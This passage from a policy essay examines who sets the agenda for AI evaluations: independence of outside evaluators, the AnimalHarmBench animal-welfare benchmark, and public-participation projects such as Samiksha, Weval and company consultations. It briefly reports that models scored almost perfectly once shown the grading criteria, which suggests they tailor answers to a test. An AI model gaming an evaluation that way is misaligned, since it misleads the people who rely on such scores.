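| Independence | No ownership or other significant business ties, full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings | Whether donors who invest in AI may fund the evaluator |
| Different viewpoints | Several evaluators across "priority risk areas", free to report disagreements | Who decides which areas have priority |
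| Transparency | Public methods, findings and terms, with only limited, temporary redactions, and direct contact with the company's board | Whether anyone has to reply |
| Protection from retaliation | No retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives unflattering results | Where the money comes from |
| Access | The same as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments | What happens if no employee assesses that risk |

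The last gap matters most for contesting exclusions. An evaluator of biological risk can ask for the same access as the company's own biology team. An evaluator of labellers' working conditions may find that the company has no team working on that subject, and so no level of access to match. The letter does say that its list is incomplete and that embedded evaluators should complement wider access for independent researchers.

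Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest checklist covers only evaluation staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, which misses people who have just left or hope to join. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR truthfully answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. But METR seems to have disclosed the talks, since Bak-Coleman cites disclosures in METR's report. AEF-1 also has a general clause on disclosing conflicts, which arguably covers such cases.

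AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the assessor but doesn't expressly forbid a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) described a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asked whether the public would trust a similar arrangement in the oil industry. These ties matter more for what evaluators choose to test than for the accuracy of their results, because evaluators who share funders and former colleagues may agree about which risks are important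 even if every result they publish is honest. The ties don't show that any result was wrong.

A company could suspend the accounts of evaluators who test without permission, or sue them for breaking its terms of use. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reports that experts at a workshop with Stanford and MIT called for legal protection. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect good-faith testing if auditors follow established practices. A small group with a new kind of test might struggle to meet that condition.

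### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared soon after the companies' pledges. The think tank accepts that evaluators will get access and asks how to make their results useful. The distinction between access and evidence matters for excluded values because an evaluator could read every internal document and still learn nothing about how a model treats dialect speakers. To produce that evidence, someone has to choose the subject, run a test the model could fail, and publish enough detail for readers to judge the result.

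Evaluators have often left out such detail. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports by developers and outside bodies from 0 to 2 on how fully they described various aspects of the evaluation. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. The latest of these reports dates from February 2025, before AEF-1, so disclosure may have improved since.

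Timing also affects how useful access is. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. They could not have caught problems that arose earlier, while the company was using the model internally.

Even good access can leave the developer in control of the agenda. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm companies' evaluations and claims, and to supplement their expertise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This gives evaluators something definite to test, but it leaves out any value the developer makes no claim about. Similarly, Romer and Rosenthal's voters could reject the setter's budget but not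 propose another.

Brundage and colleagues would reduce this control by letting auditors choose their own metrics and judge companies against regulations and industry practice as well as the companies' own claims. A value missing from all three would still be left out of the audit.

Developers have also kept control over whether outsiders test at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% on third-party replication of its evaluations, because the company committed to outside testing only where it judged deeper tests necessary. Regulators can take that choice away. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft EU rules that would give the European Commission the right to the same access as a company's own employees, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Commission would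 still have to decide what to test.

### Building a test for animal welfare

Supporters of animal welfare built a test without an invitation from any developer. *Road to AnimalHarmBench* describes how volunteers began with a set of multiple-choice questions. In November 2024, AI for Animals, now called Sentient Futures, decided to hire a contractor to turn the project into a proper benchmark. The contractor knew that the EU was consulting on its code of practice, and a separate group was working on how to include animals in it. The final code included non-human welfare among its examples of risks.

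The first version of AnimalHarmBench, presented in 2025, measured how much a model's answers increased the risk of harm to animals. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* acknowledges that the first version penalized answers that might help someone break the law, even to rescue animals, but treated legal practices such as intensive farming as neutral. A model could therefore score well by refusing to answer or by deferring to the law.

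Sentient Futures built the second version with Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that studies how to make AI more considerate of animals. Some of its 26 questions, such as a request for help with a business proposal for cricket protein bars, don't mention welfare. Another language model grades the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether an answer addresses the animals' interests, offers less harmful alternatives that cost little, and acknowledges uncertainty. A control checks that the tested model doesn't extend moral concern to things that could not plausibly feel anything.

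An answer that meets three of four equally weighted criteria scores 0.75, and the overall score is the average across questions. Inspect Evals' *ANIMA* page, which uses the benchmark's present name, gives these results for four models from 2025:

| Criterion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Avoiding prejudice between animals | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
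| Considering animals' interests | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Citing evidence about what animals can feel | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Caution about unfamiliar beings | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The page also says the grader gives 0 for meeting a criterion and 1 for failing it, but this is probably a mistake, since the builders treat higher scores as better. Low scores on citing evidence don't necessarily show indifference to animals. Sentient Futures acknowledges that the method penalizes short answers, and a brief reply about a chicken coop may have no room for research on sentience.

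*CompassionBench*, a post CaML wrote for the animal advocacy group Faunalytics, reports that in later results from CaML's public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 had the worst score and its successor, Opus 4.6, the best. CaML attributes the improvement to an instruction about harm to non-human animals in the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude. That is plausible, but other things may have changed between the two models. Scores fell when the questions were in languages other than English.

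CaML itself produced the largest improvement by training a small Llama model on 3,000 additional artificial examples, which raised its score from 0.555, the lowest in that comparison, to 0.723, the highest. This suggests that developers could raise their scores with little extra training. But CaML had helped to build the test, so it was in effect a first-party evaluator of this model. Models also scored almost perfectly when testers showed them the criteria in advance. CaML concludes that the models already have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it by default. Another explanation is that models can easily tailor their answers to criteria they have been shown.

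*An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* independently checked the second version. It tested five variants of one model, with instructions ranging from regarding animals as unfeeling machines to rejecting any preference for humans over other species. The benchmark ranked the variants in the expected order and detected even subtle shifts. This is good evidence that a higher score reflects more of what the builders mean by concern for animals. But the expected order assumes that the variant rejecting any preference for humans is the least harmful, which is part of what critics dispute.

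The benchmark is now part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests associated with the UK AI Security Institute. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* introduced another test, since added to the collection, that examines whether a model takes animals into account when it carries out an unrelated task. This matters because a model may condemn cruelty in conversation and then ignore it when making a booking. Inclusion in the collection makes a test easy to run, but it doesn't mean that the institute runs it or considers the subject a priority.

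No developer seems to report a score yet. Faunalytics mentions interest from researchers at several leading labs, some of whom said the lack of benchmarks was the main thing that had stopped them from acting. But CaML names no company that publishes results, and describes public engagement by labs as still to be achieved. Outsiders have performed two of the four acts of selection by making the test and putting it in a public collection, but nobody has to report a result or respond to a bad one.

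### Whose view of animals?

An outside evaluator can be independent of every AI company and still have strong views. One question in the animal benchmark is whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar. Claude Haiku chose the boar because its loss would matter more to the ecosystem and farmers can breed more pigs. The grader marked this as prejudice because the answer relied on wildness rather than the animals' capacity to suffer.

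A reader of the announcement objected that he saw no prejudice in this answer. He added that species can be a reasonable basis for choosing between, for instance, an octopus and a shrimp, because it correlates with things that matter morally. Sentient Futures replied that many models rank dogs above pigs only because people do, and that Haiku's answer had nothing to do with the ability to suffer.

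The reply is convincing for dogs and pigs but less so for the boar. Haiku gave a reason that many conservationists would accept, and the grader treated a disagreement between two ethical views as a fault in the model. The criterion does allow other views, since a Gemini answer passed by saying that the choice depends on whether one puts individual suffering or biodiversity first. The dispute also makes little practical difference to the results above, because all four models scored between 0.92 and 0.96 for avoiding prejudice, and dropping that criterion would probably not change which came first.

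Some AI labs have a broader worry that training for compassion will turn their models into "ardent vegans". CaML replies that the more compassionate models in its research gave gentler and more thoughtful responses without preaching. It also found that models ranked in much the same order on the benchmark as on a companion test about humans, aliens and digital minds. CaML thinks this suggests that the benchmark measures a general concern for others. The finding about gentler responses reasonably answers the worry about tone, but people can still disagree with a value when a model expresses it gently.

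The builders' better argument is that the first version favoured existing law by treating every legal practice as neutral, so a test designed to be neutral can still favour one side. This supports testing for animal welfare, but doesn't establish how much weight it should have against other values. Sentient Futures was cautious about this, writing that the criteria involve trade-offs and that there was no prescribed perfect score. CaML later called a perfect score "both desirable and achievable", which treats the criteria as a standard that every model should meet.

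The difference matters most where animal welfare conflicts with religion or culture. CaML found that many models put cultural and religious sensitivity ahead of discussing harm to animals, and considers this a serious problem. Someone who cares about religious freedom might think the same answers are appropriate. Because the builders publish their criteria and a score for each one, she can at least identify the criteria she rejects and compare the models without them.

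## Contesting exclusions through public participation

Joining a standards committee takes time and money, and building a benchmark takes technical skill. Some organizations have tried to involve people who lack these by asking them what matters and turning their answers into tests or rules for AI models. How much say the public gets depends on which decisions the organizers keep for themselves.

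### From complaint to agenda

In 1971, the political scientists Roger Cobb and Charles Elder proposed a theory of agenda building, which explains how outsiders get decision-makers to take up an issue. They distinguished the systemic agenda, which covers everything the public thinks deserves attention, from the institutional agenda, which covers what officials are actively considering. Five years later, Cobb and two colleagues described four stages in moving an issue from one to the other:

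1. Initiation: someone voices a grievance.
2. Specification: a group turns the grievance into a definite demand.
3. Expansion: the group wins the attention of more people.
4. Entrance: decision-makers put the issue on their formal agenda.

A campaign about caste might begin with complaints about chatbots' answers, continue with a draft benchmark and press coverage, and reach the fourth stage when a developer considers running the test.

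Cobb and Elder expected issues to spread further when people described them in non-technical terms, which puts anyone campaigning about benchmarks at a disadvantage. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that runs public consultations on AI, met this problem in India. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports that words like "evals" and "judges" seemed distant to local organizations, and that concrete examples from their own work were far more effective.

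An issue can reach the agenda without the people who raised it gaining any control over what happens next. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US government programmes for poor neighbourhoods, made this distinction in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs, ranked by how much power participants have over the result:

| Group | Rungs, from the bottom | What happens |
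|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Officials use the exercise to win people over or to "cure" them of their objections |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | People receive information, give opinions or sit on advisory boards, but officials decide |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | People share decisions, hold most of the votes or run the programme |

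Arnstein had in mind programmes with one main authority, such as a city government. Different people may create an AI test, adopt it, report its results and require its use, so a group can be at the top of Arnstein's ladder of participation for one of these steps and at the bottom for the rest.

### Aspen Digital's route from hunger to land

Aspen Digital's project on "community-aligned" benchmarks aims to give developers new goals that match public needs. To choose a subject, it started with a 2021 Ipsos poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, in which ending hunger ranked first. Aspen then considered which goals were furthest behind schedule, where AI might help, and which goals AI projects neglected. Only 3.6% of 13,592 projects in one database addressed hunger. This method is reasonable, but the UN's goals predate chatbots and leave out topics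 such as privacy, so the poll could not have ranked privacy first.

Aspen Digital next surveyed people who work on food security (*Feeding the Future*, 2026). Between July and September 2025, 115 participants ranked six challenges, and 98 of them went on to choose between possible strategies. The organizers left AI out of the questions because they wanted to learn what people needed before discussing what the technology could do. The top strategy was "inclusive land governance", meaning that people affected by land decisions should help make the policies and laws.

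That result depended heavily on how Aspen weighted the answers. Aspen Digital's *Annex A* (2026) gives the weights, and the main report gives each group's top ten strategies. The table compares land governance with "blended finance", which combines grants, cheap loans and technical help:

| Where participants worked | People | Weight | Rank of land governance | Rank of blended finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
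| Less developed regions | 24 | 16.13 | 1 | Below 10 |
| More developed regions | 32 | 6.57 | 7 | 1 |
| Most developed regions | 42 | 1.67 | 6 | 1 |
| No region given | 40 | 3.32 | Below 10 | 5 |

Seventeen people worked in more than one type of region, so they appear more than once. A group's influence on the final score grew with both its size and its weight, so multiplying the two gives a rough measure of influence. The 24 people in the first row account for about 387 of 800 points, or nearly half.

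Aspen had a good reason to weight the groups unequally. About 1.7 billion people in the less developed regions lack secure access to food, compared with 99 million in the most developed ones, and the sample was skewed towards North America. But two of the four groups ranked blended finance first, and it might well have won under equal weights. Whoever sets the weights in a survey has the same kind of control over the agenda as the operator of a leaderboard.

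In 2026, Aspen convened more than 40 specialists to work on AI and land governance. Aspen Digital's *AI for Food Security Working Group* lists a research scientist at Meta and staff of the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and the International Land Coalition. The Aspen Institute's *AI for Food Security Working Group Nomination Form* asked each member for about ten hours of work. In April, Aspen Digital held a roundtable on land governance in the United States, although participants working in poorer regions had done most to make the subject a priority.

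Aspen plans to have experts and AI researchers write requirements for benchmarks and then hold a public contest to build the benchmarks. The Aspen Digital project page lists the survey and the working group, but no finished benchmark.

### What the survey's questions left out

Aspen Digital's *Annex B* (2026) reproduces the survey's wording. Participants ranked six challenges: production, distribution, nutrition, institutions, finance, and inclusion. War was not among them, although an earlier Aspen report had blamed conflicts for much of the rise in food prices in 2022. A participant who thought peace mattered most could only rank the six listed challenges. If she put distribution first because fighting blocks roads, Aspen would have counted her as worried about transport.

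The questions about strategies were also closed. Participants saw four options at a time, drawn from a list of 53, and had to pick the closest to their own view even if none seemed right. They could answer "Other" when describing their expertise or employer, but not when choosing a challenge or strategy. Aspen also did not ask whether they had ever gone hungry.

Aspen told participants to answer the strategy questions "quickly and instinctively" and later discarded five people's answers because they had finished extremely quickly. Such checks are common and may have improved the data, but Aspen itself decided what counted as too fast.

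In Aspen's defence, the six challenges came partly from workshops with practitioners, and a fixed list makes answers in four languages much easier to compare. Somebody would have had to sort open answers, and could also have left things out. Aspen also published its wording and formulas, so outsiders can find these problems. A box for other answers, with the results published, would have shown whether many participants wanted an option Aspen had not thought of.

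### Writing a health benchmark in India

Samiksha, an Indian project whose name comes from a Sanskrit word for analysis, gave people more room to use their own words. CIP worked on it with Microsoft Research India and Karya, a company that pays people in low-income communities for data work. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, describe the first pilot, on chatbots for health advice:

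1. Researchers interviewed five civil-society organizations about the questions people ask and what makes a good answer.
2. They grouped the organizations' suggestions into eight topics.
3. Fifteen workers recruited by Karya wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They also translated and adapted questions from a real chatbot's records.
4. Three language models answered a selection of the questions, and 23 native speakers judged the answers, as did two language models.

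The workers' questions covered situations that a translated American benchmark would probably miss. One woman's older relatives told her to breastfeed immediately after birth, but the hospital's doctors stopped mothers from doing so. Another worker asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue.

The researchers still controlled how this material was turned into a test. The organizations wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before answering, take account of family pressure, understand dialects and direct people to nearby care. The researchers condensed their advice on good answers into four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, and completeness without wordiness. A model that sensibly asked a patient for more information might therefore lose marks for an incomplete answer. The organizations also disagreed about accuracy. One saw a use for reassuring answers that might be slightly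 misleading, while another wanted full accuracy with references. By scoring accuracy, the researchers mostly sided with the second.

Even the examples influenced what workers wrote. After reading a sample question about snake bites, several wrote about rat bites, so Hamna and colleagues planned to use less specific examples in later rounds.

The choice of judges affected the ranking. When people compared two answers and simply chose the one they preferred, they favoured Alibaba's Qwen3 overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as a judge, favoured Sarvam-M, an Indian model. The two AI judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human scores. An organizer who used AI judges to save money could therefore ask the community's questions but get scores that mostly fail to reflect its opinion of the answers.

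Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* reports that the partners launched the results at an official event before India's AI summit. The organizations in the pilot received no payment, but Hamna and colleagues said they would in future pay the groups and invite them to review topics and scoring rules before work began. That would move the organizations closer to what Arnstein calls partnership, provided the researchers could not simply overrule them.

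### Global surveys and tests that anyone can write

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also runs Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions and surveys about AI. CIP's *Democracy and AI* says that six dialogues in 2025 involved over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries. In one result, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. This may reflect a low opinion of local politicians more than a wish to hand decisions to AI. A question about judges or doctors might have produced a very different figure.

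The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) invites research labs, AI companies, civil-society groups and governments to submit some of the questions for its *Global Dialogues* "in pursuit of their own agendas". This opens the agenda to more organizations, but a company that submits a question also chooses what the public gets to answer. A reader of CIP's annual review complained that the organizers controlled the topics, the participants and the sessions. He proposed a database where anyone could post any opinion and nobody could delete it, but someone would still have to decide which of the millions of opinions to turn into tests.

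Weval, the other main project of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), is a free platform where people write their own tests for AI models. CIP's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives the example of a doctor in Mumbai who describes cases from her clinic and what a good answer should contain. Weval then runs her test on widely used models. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP and local groups used Weval to test models on practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic and irrelevant answers, often even when the testers supplied local context.

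The Weval test of political bias shows how the public can help define a disputed term. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own definition of political bias. CIP instead had about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives deliberate about it, which led to 400 prompts and 107 scoring criteria. CIP reports over 70% agreement across the political groups about what counts as bias. A definition that people on several sides accept is harder to dismiss as the developer's own. But the participants were all American, so the definition may not suit users in countries with other political divisions.

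### Consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023, Anthropic and CIP ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, using Polis, a website for large group discussions. Participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers supplied some statements to start the discussion, removed others that they considered irrelevant or hateful, and combined similar ones. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's own rules.

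The two sets of rules overlapped by about half, and the public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The model trained on the public's version was about as capable as the other model and showed less bias on BBQ. BBQ was a fair check, but the participants whose rules were being tested had not chosen it.

In its collective alignment project, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked a similar number of people from several countries to compare possible answers to sensitive questions. It checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Most preferences agreed with the document. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others.

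Cobb and his colleagues noted that leaders sometimes put an issue on the agenda themselves and then look for public support. Both consultations began this way. The companies had decided that the public should comment on their models' behaviour, but neither company asked the public which tests belonged in a system card.

### Who controlled each step

Where each project stands on the ladder is a matter of judgement, but the differences are fairly clear:

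| Project | Who set the questions | Who could discard or reweight answers | Where the public entered | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen's survey | Aspen, after workshops with experts | Aspen | Choosing a subject, before anyone made a test | Consultation |
| Global Dialogues | CIP and its partners | CIP | The same | Consultation |
| Samiksha pilot | Researchers chose topics, workers wrote questions | Researchers and Karya's coordinators | Making a test | Placation |
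| Weval | The person who writes the test | Mostly the same person | Making a test | Close to citizen control, for making only |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Participants, after the researchers' examples | Researchers | Writing rules for a model | Consultation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Revising rules for a model | Consultation |

None of these projects gave the public a vote on which tests developers adopt or report, or on which tests the law requires. Even Weval, which gives its users the most control over a test, doesn't let them decide what a company does with it.

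The organizers also depend on the companies to some extent. CIP lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Mistral among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders. OpenAI hosted an event for a CIP contest, and an OpenAI scientist was one of the judges. These relationships give CIP a chance of being heard inside the labs. They could also make it reluctant to press for a test that would embarrass several partners, though nothing in its published work shows that this has happened.

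### Small samples and missing expertise

Critics can fairly call many of these samples small or unrepresentative. The 15 workers in the Samiksha pilot were between 19 and 36 years old and all but one had gone to university, yet one of their topics was caring for the elderly. Global Dialogues is much larger, but if every dialogue covered all 70 countries, each one reached only about 24 people per country on average. Even with a random sample, a result of 50% from 24 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

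Fifteen volunteers can be enough to discover that a test has left something out, because it may take only one person to notice. A good question about papaya leaves belongs in a health benchmark whether or not most Indians would have asked it. But fifteen people can be far too few to decide how much weight the subject should have, because the organizers then need to know how many people care about it and how strongly.

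The objection that the public lacks expertise is stronger when the public also marks the answers. Samiksha's workers judged accuracy from general knowledge, so a confidently stated medical error could have fooled them. The best reply is to divide the work, with patients judging whether an answer fits their lives and doctors judging whether it is safe. In another Weval project, 20 medical professionals reviewed questions about maternal health in three Indian languages. For the larger version of Samiksha, experts checked a sample of the community's judgements.

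### Majorities and minorities

Like opinion surveys, consultations that count votes tend to rank a value low if it matters greatly to only a few people, so they can reproduce the exclusions they are supposed to correct. CIP tries to reduce this problem with "bridging", a way of combining opinions that favours statements supported by groups that usually disagree.

Bridging protects small groups from a majority that ignores them, but less so from one that opposes them. A proposal to test for caste prejudice might have overwhelming support among Dalits and little among dominant castes. A bridging rule that required support from both would let the dominant castes veto it.

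Letting a group write its own test avoids the need for a vote. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* takes this approach, with examples such as Mexican support networks checking whether a model can counsel victims of domestic violence in Spanish. But it also proposes combining such tests into composite leaderboards. Somebody then has to decide how much the Mexican test counts relative to hundreds of others, so a small group could get its test onto the platform and still have almost no effect on the ranking.

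A vote doesn't always work against minorities, however. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from the 2023 consultation about respect for disability rights to the model's guiding rules. The participants supported this principle, though most of them presumably had no disability.

### Has any of it changed a model?

Arnstein thought that consultation on its own was a sham, because it gave people no assurance that anyone would act on their opinions. The disability principle and OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec are evidence against the strongest version of this complaint, since both companies changed documents that guide their models and credited their consultations for the changes. But the changes were small, and each company decided which ones to accept.

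The evidence that publicly made tests influence developers is weaker. The Collective Intelligence Project says that its evaluations influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025, but it names no model that a developer changed and no system card that reports a Weval score. Labs may have used the results privately, but without a named example, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer changed a model because of a test or read the results and set them aside.

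Anthropic's work in India is the most likely to provide a clear example of the public's work entering a developer's own testing. In January 2026, CIP said it would launch benchmarks with Anthropic at the Indian summit the following month. At the summit, Anthropic described evaluations on farming and law as work in progress with Karya, CIP and Indian non-profits. It said that the results would inform future models and that it intended to publish the tests. Anthropic would still decide whether to report the scores.

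Even then, the effect will be hard to measure. Anthropic had started improving its training data in ten Indian languages six months earlier and reported that its models had already got better, so a higher score in Hindi would not show that the community's test had caused the improvement. OpenAI instead made its own benchmark of Indian languages and culture, IndQA, which Sivaram describes in *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?* In Cobb and Elder's terms, Indian languages have entered the developers' agenda, but the developers need not use tests that Indian communities wrote.

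Governments could give those tests more force. CIP wants Samiksha to inform Indian states' decisions about which AI systems to buy and authorize. If a state refused to buy a health chatbot without a Samiksha score, a developer that wanted the contract would have to run the test and disclose the result, even if it had never planned to report a score in its system card.
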